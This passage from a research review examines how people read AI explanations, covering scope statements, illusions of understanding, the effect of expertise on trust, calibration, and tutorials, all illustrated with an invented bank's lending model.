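In an online test, 316 people saw either attributions or ICE curves. Some received only a brief note on what the explanation shows, others used a restricted chatbot that stated the scope but offered no further explanation, and the rest used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. People could answer four of these questions from the explanation, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this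 explanation".

| Correct on the six unanswerable questions | Note only | Scope stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the scope raised accuracy by 21.0 percentage points for attributions and 17.9 for ICE curves. The full Navigator added another 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 for ICE curves. All four gains were statistically significant.

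Participants became better at telling these six questions apart from the answerable ones. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would get all six right, so caution alone could have produced the gains on them, but accuracy on the answerable questions rose too. With the full Navigator, it was 80.4 percent for attributions, compared with 67.6 percent for the note alone, and it rose by 13.4 points for ICE curves.

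The finding that extra explanations are not enough comes only from the nine interviews, because no group in the online test received extra explanations without a statement of scope. Participants took the test immediately after the chatbot session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. Even with the full Navigator, people got about a third of the unanswerable questions about attributions wrong, and about two fifths of those about ICE curves.

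Participants often wanted information that their explanation lacked. A language model classified 77.5 percent of the questions in the chat logs as going beyond the explanation's scope. Participants who saw attributions rated them as less detailed when the chatbot only stated the limits than when they had just the brief note, though the attributions were of the same kind. A bank's explanations may become less popular if it states their scope honestly but offers nothing more.

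### Choosing a second explanation

An earlier proposal deals with how to choose the second explanation. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, recommend one that adds new information, possibly at a different level of detail, and repeats little of the first. The two should still have enough in common for a reader to connect them. The paper expresses the trade-off as a subtraction:

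information gain = information in the second explanation − information shared with the first

If the second explanation contains ten units of information and shares three with the first, it adds seven. With no overlap it would add ten, but readers might then be unable to connect the two.

For this reason, the proposal pairs a counterfactual with an attribution for the same person. For example, an attribution might show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted heart attack risk, and the patient could wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. Without the attribution to correct it, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most. A ranking of inputs across all patients would overlap too little with the counterfactual,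 and a set of decision rules would overlap too much.

The proposal lets the designer choose how to measure information, for example by an explanation's length or its number of inputs, so the result of the subtraction depends on that choice. The paper also reports no user test, and the later interviews give some reason to doubt the proposal. One participant who saw the recommended pair in the side-by-side display still used the counterfactual to confirm a misreading of an ICE curve. But these participants had already formed their misreadings, and the pair might work better if people saw it from the start.

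### Feeling that one understands

People ask about a gap only if they notice it, and they often overestimate how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

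Participants rated their understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found this overestimation in experts as well as novices.

One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts produce the result. A loan officer who uses the debt ratio every day may feel that she understands why it predicts default. If she had to write down the steps from a high ratio to a missed payment, she might find she couldn't say when savings or a second income would prevent one.

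In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read attributions for single predictions. According to Xuan and colleagues, those people drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases. At the bank, an officer might correctly read the lists for three applicants, see the debt ratio at the top of each, and wrongly conclude that the model always gives it the most weight.

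### Carrying a rule into another domain

Someone who fully understands one model can still misread another. Suppose the bank has a second model for business loans, in which each percentage point of debt ratio adds 0.002 to the predicted risk instead of 0.006. A ratio 15 points above average then adds 0.03, but an officer who applies the rule she learned from household loans will expect 0.09.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied this error with two pairs of models. One pair predicted the risk of diabetes and of heart disease, and the other predicted levels of small and larger particles in polluted air. In an initial study with 16 students, those who received no explanation of the second model tended to apply the first model's weights to it. One explicitly multiplied each input by the first model's weight. Students who saw separate explanations of both models found it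 burdensome to memorise two sets of weights.

The researchers' alternative display shows how each weight changes between the models:

weight in the second model = scale × weight in the first model

The weight for body mass index is about the same for heart disease as for diabetes, while the weight for age is 1.6 times as large. Average blood sugar has a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. The method favours scales of exactly 1, so that people have only a few differences to learn.

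In the main experiment, 400 online participants generally did best with this display. People who used it estimated the second model's explained output more accurately than those who saw no explanation of it or only one model's explanation. They were also better at describing how much the weights differed.

Another experiment, with 222 participants, used pairs of models with different inputs, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other. The display needed a grid of numbers to connect the inputs, and it helped less consistently with the health models. Two students interviewed for the experiment, one in nursing and one in public administration, did not understand the grid. Wang and colleagues designed the display for people who are comfortable with numbers and paid participants bonuses for accuracy, so it might help less in ordinary use.

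These experiments measured whether people understood the models, not whether they understood disease or air pollution. The reversed effect of blood sugar, for example, correctly describes the heart disease model, which also takes account of age, weight and other inputs. But it would be dangerous to conclude that high blood sugar protects the heart, because diabetes raises the risk of heart disease.

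### Changing beliefs about the domain

Explanations of a model can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, first studied this with 607 laypeople in an investment game. The investor can keep ten units of money or lend them to a borrower. If she lends them, the investor ends up with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise.

Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They first made ten decisions on their own, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and some also saw feature attributions. Finally, they assessed the first ten borrowers again without the AI.

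The predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how much weight people gave each trait. Those who had seen attributions gave competitiveness about 149 percent more weight in the final round and patience about 59 percent more. Both attributions matched what people already believed. Investors had originally relied most on agreeableness, which the AI hardly used. They gave it less weight while they could see the attributions but went back to relying on it afterwards.

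The attributions also made people's decisions worse:

| Share of best-paying decisions | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and attributions | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The losses with the AI came from highly competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. People who saw attributions refused to lend in 46.5 percent of these cases, compared with 21.2 percent for people who saw only the prediction. They drew a conclusion the attribution doesn't support. Suppose the average predicted chance of repayment is 0.55, and a borrower's competitiveness contributes −0.15 and their other traits +0.20. The prediction for this borrower is 0.60, so lending is worthwhile on average. The −0.15 isn't an additional reason to refuse, because the prediction already includes it.

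Domain expertise did not prevent such changes in belief. In a second study, 153 German real-estate professionals estimated how much a flat's city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters each add to the price per square metre. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP values, and estimated the three amounts again. On average, these estimates changed by about €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with predictions and SHAP values.

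The professionals gave more weight to SHAP values that agreed with their earlier beliefs. When a feature's SHAP value was €100 higher, their later estimate was about €47 higher if the SHAP value had the same sign as their earlier belief, and about €30 higher if it had the opposite sign. For beliefs they had held with high confidence, the figures were about €45 and €15. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, because an explanation should count equally whether or not it agrees with what one already thinks.

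The new beliefs also affected the prices that professionals gave in a city the AI had not covered. The SHAP values came from flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where a high share of Green voters added about €652 to the predicted price and a low share subtracted about €613. Each professional then priced one flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market.

| Average estimate per square metre | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and SHAP values |
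|---|---|---|---|
| Few Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Professionals who had seen SHAP values priced the two kinds of district nearly €3,000 apart, while those without help priced them about €500 apart. The statistical evidence was weaker for districts with many Green voters, and the groups did not differ significantly in how close their estimates were to the real prices.

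Revising a belief after seeing an explanation can be reasonable, since a model may have found a pattern that professionals missed. But SHAP values from Frankfurt and Cologne do not show whether that pattern holds in Chemnitz.

### Lists of risk factors

The experiments on leaky explanations and on transfer between models studied incomplete explanations of models. Rozenblit and Keil studied incomplete domain knowledge that people already had. Bauer and colleagues measured how explanations of a model changed people's beliefs about a domain. None of these experiments tested how people read a domain explanation that is true but incomplete, such as a list of risk factors without exceptions or interactions.

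There is good reason to expect similar errors. Suppose the bank's borrowers fall into four groups of equal size with these default rates:

| | Light debts | Heavy debts |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 5% | 8% |
| Irregular income | 10% | 40% |

On average, 7.5 percent of borrowers with light debts default, compared with 24 percent of those with heavy debts, so the note "Heavy debts more than triple the risk of default" is true. But a loan officer who applies it to someone with a steady income will expect heavy debts to raise the risk from 5 percent to about 16 percent, when they raise it only to 8 percent. A list that names heavy debts and irregular income as separate risk factors also doesn't show that the two together are far worse than either alone.

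In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because causes work in combination and only under certain conditions. For example, heavy debts alone don't make a borrower default, but heavy debts, a lost job and no savings together may. Another borrower may default because of an illness, without heavy debts. A risk factor therefore usually contributes to default only in combination with others, and only for some borrowers, but a bare list of risk factors makes each one look like a cause that works by itself.

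Readers may not notice what is missing. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* discusses people who watch explanations of natural phenomena and assume that because they understand what they can observe, they also understand the mechanism behind it. That study concerns domain knowledge in videos that contain misconceptions, which are false rather than incomplete. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they believe its source knows more than it does. A short note on a bank's official screen could easily have this effect.

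Researchers could test whether people read an incomplete list as complete by adapting the method from the Explanation Navigator study. One group of loan officers would see only a list of risk factors, and another would see the same list with its main exceptions and interactions. Both groups would answer questions about lending, with "cannot tell from this list" as an option. Some of the questions could not be answered from the list. If the first group mostly gave definite answers to those questions, its members would be reading the list as complete.

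Correcting the error would probably be harder than it was for model explanations. The limits of an attribution follow from how the method calculates it, so a developer can write one description of them that applies to every applicant. But the exceptions to a lending rule depend on borrowers' circumstances, and nobody can list them all. A loan officer who reads that debts ending soon are an exception may assume there are no others.

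## How does the user's own expertise change the result?

A loan officer who reads that debts ending soon are an exception may already know several others, either from a course or from watching borrowers for twenty years. *Practical experience*, which people gain by doing the work, differs from domain expertise, and many people have much more of one than the other.

Zhao, Castelle and Turkay (October 2025) interviewed people who diagnose faults in bearings and distinguished expertise from experience. Practitioners with plenty of both understood the AI's explanations but relied on them less. Those with experience but little expertise were more easily misled. Those with expertise but little experience trusted the explanations but struggled to use them.

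The earlier example of the cracked bearing illustrates how this could happen. A technician who has replaced bearings for twenty years may never have calculated how often the balls should hit a crack. If an explanation highlights a peak at 120 Hz when the crack frequency is 75 Hz, she can't tell that it is the wrong peak. A newly qualified engineer can do the calculation and is reassured when the explanation highlights 75 Hz. But the shaft turns 25 times a second, and a loose mounting can also cause vibration at multiples of the shaft's speed, including 75 Hz. Someone who had worked on many such machines would check the mounting before ordering a new bearing.

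A small interview study can show that these kinds of practitioner exist and suggest why they behave differently, but it can't measure how common each pattern is. Because each pattern is based on only a few people, some other difference between them, such as their attitude to new software, could also explain it.

Most experiments don't separate experience from expertise. Researchers choose "experts" by whatever they can check, such as university courses, a job or a score on a short test, so two studies of experts may have tested quite different people.

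### Spotting errors in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain

One way around this problem is to test the same people in two domains. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland to judge how a neural network had read handwritten digits. Half were digits that participants had read since childhood, and half were in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India. Participants first saw a standard version of each numeral with its label. Then, for every handwritten digit, they saw the network's answer and, as an explanation, the three most similar images from its training data. In each script, the network identified 12 digits correctly and nine incorrectly.

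| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people judged right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a right answer | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages exclude ratings at the midpoint of the scale. In the remaining ratings, people accepted errors in the unfamiliar script more often than they rejected them.

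Someone who grew up with ordinary digits knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, while a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. A single standard version of a Kannada numeral doesn't show how much the handwriting can vary before it becomes a different numeral. The three similar images may not show this either, because a network that has confused two numerals will tend to find examples that resemble its mistake.

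Participants did not seem to notice that the explanations were not helping them. They rated the explanations of errors 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness in the unfamiliar script and 3.5 in the familiar one. Their trust in the system did not differ between the scripts either.

Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors without them. Kenny and colleagues (2021) included a group without explanations in an earlier study, but only for familiar digits. In that study, showing people similar examples made the network's errors seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors.

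Older research on perception supports the idea that such skills are specific to a domain. In an experiment that Ford and Keane cite, fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at comparing fingerprints, but did no better with upside-down faces. Practice seems to matter as well as knowledge. In another study they cite, trainee pathologists gradually became more efficient at finding the important details in an image during their residencies.

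### Experts and first impressions

People who can spot an AI's errors may react too strongly to the first few. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* with 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. A simulated AI named each animal and highlighted parts of the picture. It was right 19 times and wrong 21 times. Some participants saw all the right answers first, and others all the wrong ones. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

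The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The order made no clear difference to the novices. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, which was 47.5 percent.

The order of right and wrong answers strongly affected trust among people with entomology training. Those who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors started, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the system then got 19 animals right in a row. The group that saw the errors first had much lower trust on average, although both groups saw the same 40 answers. Their averages would have been about the same if trust had risen after correct answers as readily as it fell after errors.

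Participants' comments help explain this. Of the 27 trained people who saw the errors first, eight said their trust had risen, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen even though the answers had improved. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

The experts' distrust was reasonable because the system was wrong more often than right overall. But if a company fixed a faulty model halfway through a trial, experts who had seen the early version might keep rejecting good advice. This under-reliance is a prediction, because Nourani and colleagues measured trust and users' estimates of the system's accuracy but did not measure how often people would have followed its advice.

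An entomologist made the highlights in this study by marking the parts of the animal that she would use to identify it. The explanation could therefore point to the right features even when the AI gave the wrong name. A trained person could look at the wings and see that the name was wrong, while a novice saw only that the explanation pointed to sensible features. Similarly, doctors in the chest X-ray study more often accepted a wrong diagnosis when it came with a correct description of the image.

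Most of the novices were studying computing subjects, so they probably knew more about AI than the entomologists did. People who know that image classifiers often work well might start with more trust, regardless of what they know about insects.

Experts can recognise good reasons as well as bad ones, so they aren't always more sceptical than non-experts. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2021), whose work Ford and Keane also discuss, found that explanations raised domain experts' trust in a decision support system but not that of non-experts.

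### Knowing something the AI does not

Entomologists can catch the AI's errors because they can identify the animal from the photograph themselves. In other tasks, catching an error may require a fact that the model lacks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tried to create this situation in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, where 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year.

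Each worker saw eight attributes of a person, including age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute, the screen showed how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. Half of the workers used an AI that had all eight attributes. The other half used an AI that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and their screen labelled marital status as extra information for the worker.

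Knowing marital status, and knowing that the AI lacked it, did not change how often people switched to the AI's answer or how accurate they were. One reason is that marital status added little to the prediction. On ordinary test data, the AI was 84 percent accurate with it and 83 percent accurate without it, so the other seven attributes must have carried most of the same information. By contrast, the loan officer who discovered that a car loan would end next month knew something the bank's model could not have worked out from the debt ratio.

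The workers also tended to have difficulty with the same cases as the AI. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately included many hard cases, on which the AI was right 75 percent of the time and people working alone were right 65 percent. They grouped the cases by the AI's confidence, and people did worse than the AI in every group, including the one where its confidence was lowest.

This overlap limited the value of showing workers the AI's confidence. Half of them saw a confidence score with each case, such as "correct 9 times out of 10". They relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80 percent, as a designer would hope, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no score. When the AI was unsure, they could fall back only on their own judgement, which was no better than the AI's.

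In a second experiment, nine more people saw feature attributions instead of confidence scores. The attributions did not improve their reliance or accuracy. With nine people in each group, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

Senoner and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that explanations improved performance among factory workers and in a medical task. The type of task may account for part of the difference. If an explanation marks a spot on a product, a worker can check it for a scratch. But a user who sees a bar chart showing that marital status raised a predicted income learns only how the AI used a fact already on the screen.

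The gap in accuracy between the person and the AI also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. The AI was right 87 percent of the time and people only 51 percent. Explanations improved people's decisions in that experiment, but they appeared to make people accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting more advice in this way would not have helped people who were as accurate as the AI on their own.

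Expertise therefore helps most when a person can judge the case independently and makes different errors from the AI. Bird experts in the study by Morrison and colleagues could judge for themselves from the photographs, which is probably why mismatched examples helped them keep their own correct answers. People who predict incomes, or whether a stranger will repay a loan, have much less evidence to judge from.

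### Experts' judgement of their own ability

When expertise doesn't provide a reliable verdict, an expert has to recognise this in order to know when to defer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on whether explanations of an AI can help. Their subject is *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. The researchers measured one aspect of it, calibration, with a subtraction:

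calibration gap = expected share of right answers − actual share of right answers

An estate agent who expects to price 75 percent of flats correctly but gets only two out of four right is overconfident by 25 percentage points (75 − 50).

In the first experiment, 149 German real-estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats from eight characteristics, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10 percent of the listing price. For each flat, the agents chose whether to use their own prediction or hand the task to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Before they started, about half saw charts of how each characteristic affected the AI's predictions on average, but no explanations for the four flats themselves.

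| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own predictions right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on flats that agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on flats that agents handed over | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error on all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The calibration gap, the difference between expected and actual accuracy, shrank from about 43 to 29 points. Lower expectations account for about three quarters of the change, and the small rise in actual accuracy was not statistically significant. Agents became less confident in themselves, which was justified, and their opinion of the AI did not improve significantly.

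They also handed over more flats, but this accounts for only part of the improvement. If agents without the explanation had handed over 54 percent of flats and made the same average errors as before, the overall error would have been about €290,000:

0.54 × €130,366 + 0.46 × €477,712 = €290,145

The other €106,000 or so of the improvement came from smaller errors on each side, mostly on the flats agents kept. This suggests they had become better at choosing which flats to keep.

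The charts do not seem to have taught the agents to price flats, which was another possible explanation. To check, the researchers made agents decide on one of their four flats before they saw any of its characteristics, so that they had no basis for a good choice. If agents had learned about pricing, their errors on such flats should also have fallen, but they did not. The agents also gave each characteristic about the same weight as before.

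By contrast, Bauer and colleagues found that property professionals' beliefs did change after they saw SHAP values. One likely reason is that they saw values for the flats they were pricing and could use them each time, while the agents in this experiment saw general charts and a few examples once, at the start.

Even with the explanation, agents would have been more accurate if they had left every estimate to the AI, whose average error across all flats was €113,524. They spent about 12 minutes on the whole study and could not visit a flat or look up what similar ones nearby had cost, so their low accuracy is not a good measure of how well they do their job.

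The second experiment, in April 2025, had 200 participants who worked in finance or insurance. They predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub had repaid their loans, and could again hand each case to an AI. The explanation reduced the calibration gap from 11.8 to 4.2 points. It raised the share of loans that people handed over from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and the share of correct predictions from 63.2 to 66 percent.

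This time people also stated how confident they were about each loan, so the researchers could study *resolution*, or how well a person's confidence separates the cases she gets right from those she gets wrong. They called a loan easy if at least 70 percent of people in a preliminary study had predicted it correctly, and hard otherwise.

| | Accuracy in the preliminary study | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
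|---|---|---|---|
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

The explanation lowered confidence more on hard loans than on easy ones, which improved resolution, but resolution remained poor. People were 34 points more accurate on easy loans than on hard ones, while their confidence differed by only 2.3 points without the explanation and 5.2 points with it. On easy loans, people were already underconfident, and the explanation made them more so. A loan officer who is underconfident might hand over cases she could have judged well.

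In both experiments, the explanation affected people mostly when it showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, seemingly because this surprised them. For example, a loan officer who sees that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may realise that she had never considered new clients separately, and trust her own judgement of them less.

Doubting one's own judgement after a surprising explanation is sound only if the AI has learned something true and useful. The paper acknowledges that explanations of a model with spurious patterns could lower people's confidence without good reason. For example, a pneumonia model from the mid-1990s counted asthma as a sign of low risk. A doctor who was surprised by this and doubted her own judgement would have deferred to the model on patients with asthma, whom it could harm. To tell whether to doubt herself or the model,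 she would have to find out where the pattern came from, which a chart of the model's average behaviour doesn't show.

### Private information and the value of an explanation

The experiments so far gave people explanations whether or not they wanted them. In practice, a loan officer may have to open another screen or wait for a colleague to get an explanation, so she has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice with people who acted as loan officers. The participants decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with help from an AI's predictions of default.

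Some people avoided explanations because of what they might learn. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants more often overrode its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit. When their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This fits what economists call willful ignorance, since a person who never sees the reason doesn't have to choose between fairness and money. Participants avoided explanations less when these were described as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

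In a secondary experiment, participants also undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information about the case and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this mistake to a failure of contingent reasoning, the process of working out in advance what one would do after each possible answer.

The invented bank shows why this is difficult. The bank still earns $3,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses $7,000 from a default, so lending pays only if the chance of repayment is above 70 percent. Suppose the AI advises the officer to refuse 100 applicants, and she knows privately that all of them have large debts that end next month. The AI had one of two main reasons for each refusal:

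| AI's main reason | Applicants | Would repay | Expected result of lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt ratio | 50 | 80% | +$1,000 each |
| Missed payments | 50 | 40% | −$3,000 each |

Without the explanations, the officer knows only that 60 percent of the 100 applicants would repay, so she refuses them all and earns nothing. With the explanations, she can approve the 50 whose only serious problem is about to disappear, for an expected profit of $50,000. The explanations are therefore worth $500 per applicant.

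The explanation wouldn't help a colleague who didn't know when the debts ended. Among all applicants refused for a high debt ratio, including those whose debts run for years, perhaps 65 percent would repay, and the colleague would still refuse them. The officer's private information doesn't help by itself either, because it leaves the chance of repayment at 60 percent, which is below the threshold, so her decision changes only when she has both. If she asks herself whether the explanation would be useful in general, or whether she already knows enough about these applicants, she probably won't open it. To see its use, she has to imagine reading "high debt ratio" and remember that this applicant's ratio will soon be out of date.

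## How do people learn to read AI explanations?

The loan officer can use the reason "high debt ratio" only if she reads it correctly. She needs to know what the number beside it measures and for which applicants the model tends to be wrong. She also needs to know enough about lending to notice when a reason makes no sense.

Even people with technical training can misread SHAP values. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched data scientists use SHAP, and one of the more expert participants could not tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is actually a feature's contribution to a single prediction. In the bank's linear model, the debt ratio has a slope of 0.006 per percentage point, but it contributes +0.09 to the applicant's predicted risk. An officer who mistook +0.09 for the slope would expect a one-point fall in the debt ratio to lower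 the predicted risk by nine percentage points instead of 0.6.

Knowledge of the field helps people catch other mistakes. The data scientists were working with passenger records from the Titanic, and one novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women. The novice then thought the prediction for a single passenger fitted this pattern. Another novice correctly read from the plots that women were more likely to survive. Anyone who knew that women and children had priority for the lifeboats would have had reason to recheck the plot.

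### AI expertise is no safeguard

Naqvi and colleagues sorted their 23 participants into 12 experts and 11 novices using an AI literacy test, which they checked against interviews. Each participant explored the Titanic data using a trained model, SHAP plots and a SHAP tutorial, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The novices got 80.9 percent right on average and the experts 74.2 percent. Both groups rated their confidence in their answers at about 6 on a seven-point scale.

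The researchers attribute this reversal more to working style than to ability. Novices spent longer on the tutorial, studied the plots closely and memorised details. Experts started from their own hypotheses about the data, examined one representative plot and skimmed similar ones. Many experts stopped consulting some plots once they felt they understood enough.

But there may be no reversal to explain. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points for novices and 17.3 for experts. The standard error of the difference between the groups is therefore about seven points:

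√(16.4² / 11 + 17.3² / 12) ≈ 7.0

The observed difference is 6.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The questions were also about interpreting the model's outputs, so experts gained nothing by asking whether the data were sound. No participant was older than 30, so the experts had had limited time to gain experience.

How the participants worked is more informative than their scores. Novices treated SHAP as the truth and did not check it by other methods. Experts often dismissed it and wrote their own code instead. Several did so because they blamed SHAP for odd patterns that came from the data or the model, and only two told these problems apart.

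Suppose a bank clerk types an applicant's monthly income as $600 instead of $6,000, and the officer's screen shows "income +0.12". The attribution is correct, because the model did receive an income of $600. If the officer concludes that SHAP is unreliable, she will ignore the entry and miss the typing error it could have revealed.

AI expertise may also make people trust numbers too much. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked people with and without an AI background about three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another just stated each action, and the third displayed its Q-values, which are learned estimates of how useful each possible action is.

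If the third robot shows 0.74 for moving right and 0.31 for moving left, it moves right because 0.74 is larger, but a reader still doesn't know whether a boulder is coming from the left. Both groups still had what Ehsan and colleagues call unwarranted faith in numbers, but for different reasons. An earlier version of the paper, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), reports that people with an AI background were more inclined to over-trust numbers. The study measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed, so it does not show whether these people would also follow wrong advice more often.

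It can even be hard to tell who has AI expertise. Naqvi and colleagues first recruited from public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on the literacy test. Interviews then showed that most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Self-ratings of AI literacy didn't help either, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The researchers disregarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. A bank that checks its staff's training with an online quiz could have the same problem.

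### Tutorials before use

A tutorial can teach people the patterns a model uses before they make decisions with it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* with 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half came from a travel website, and half from online workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear model could tell them apart 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

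The model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. People writing about an imagined stay are more likely to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A highlight on "Chicago" is a model explanation, and it looks arbitrary to readers who lack this domain knowledge.

Lai and colleagues compared five tutorials. One was a list of guidelines from research on deception, for example that genuine reviews say more about the size and layout of rooms. Three others each used ten example reviews, chosen at random or by one of two algorithms that favoured important words. The fifth combined the guidelines with examples. For each example, learners first guessed whether the review was genuine. They then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the ten words that mattered most to it. Words that suggested a genuine review were green, and words that suggested a fake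 were red.

In the first experiment, 480 online participants took one of the tutorials or none, then judged 20 new reviews without help from the AI. Accuracy after a tutorial was around 60 percent. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. The carefully selected examples were no better than random ones.

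Learners' opinions of the tutorials did not reliably reflect what they had learned. The combined tutorial was the most popular, and 90 percent of those who took it called it useful. Yet as a group, they did no better than people who took the other tutorials, and their advantage over the untrained group was not statistically significant.

An earlier study with 16 engineering students suggests why the gains were small. Twelve of them saw examples, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. Seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Students invented reasons to help them remember, and said they would have learned better if the tutorial had explained each word. None of the five tutorials in the experiment gave this kind of domain explanation for each highlighted word, so the experiment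 could not show whether it would help.

In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most of them could then use the AI's help while judging reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to around 70 percent. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve on that. Single-colour highlights, which showed which words mattered but not in which direction, did not help significantly.

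Lai and colleagues argue that the red and green highlights leave people more control over a decision because they don't show the model's answer. But a reader can often guess that answer by checking whether a review contains more red or green, so the gain may not come from better judgement of the reviews. The best results were also no better than in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, which had no such tutorial, although comparisons between separate experiments are uncertain.

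A third experiment compared the linear model with BERT, which was more accurate (90.9 percent). People performed better with tutorials and explanations from the linear model. A bank that wants its staff to learn from a model may therefore have to train them with a less accurate one.

### Practice on the model's mistakes

The tutorials had another gap. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly, so learners never saw it fail. This is likely when the examples come from the data that the model was trained on, where it makes fewer errors. New examples would not reliably solve the problem. If the model is right on 86.3 percent of new reviews, the chance that ten random ones contain no error is still 23 percent:

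0.863¹⁰ ≈ 0.23

A trainer teaching people where the model fails therefore has to include errors deliberately. At the bank, the loan officer could practise on ten past applications, four of which the model had misjudged because a large debt was about to end. She would make her own decision on each one, then see the model's reasons and what the borrower did. The trainer would also have to tell her that the model is wrong far less often than four times in ten. Otherwise she might distrust it too much, like the entomologists who saw an AI's errors first and never recovered their trust.

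This kind of practice needs feedback. Simkute's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, draws on decades of research into human expertise and notes that repeating a task without feedback is usually not enough to build it. People also learn more when they choose which combinations of facts to test than when they only watch.

In lending, however, useful feedback is hard to get. A loan can take years to repay, so the practice cases have to be old. They also have to be loans the bank made, so the applicant whose car loan was about to end could be included only if someone had approved her against the model's advice. A bank that always followed the model would have examples of bad loans the model had recommended, but none of good customers the model had rejected.

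Lai and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, which training can raise without making people better at rejecting wrong advice. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how machine learning literacy training affects laypeople's reliance, and *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used a debugging exercise to encourage appropriate reliance.

### Asking questions about an explanation

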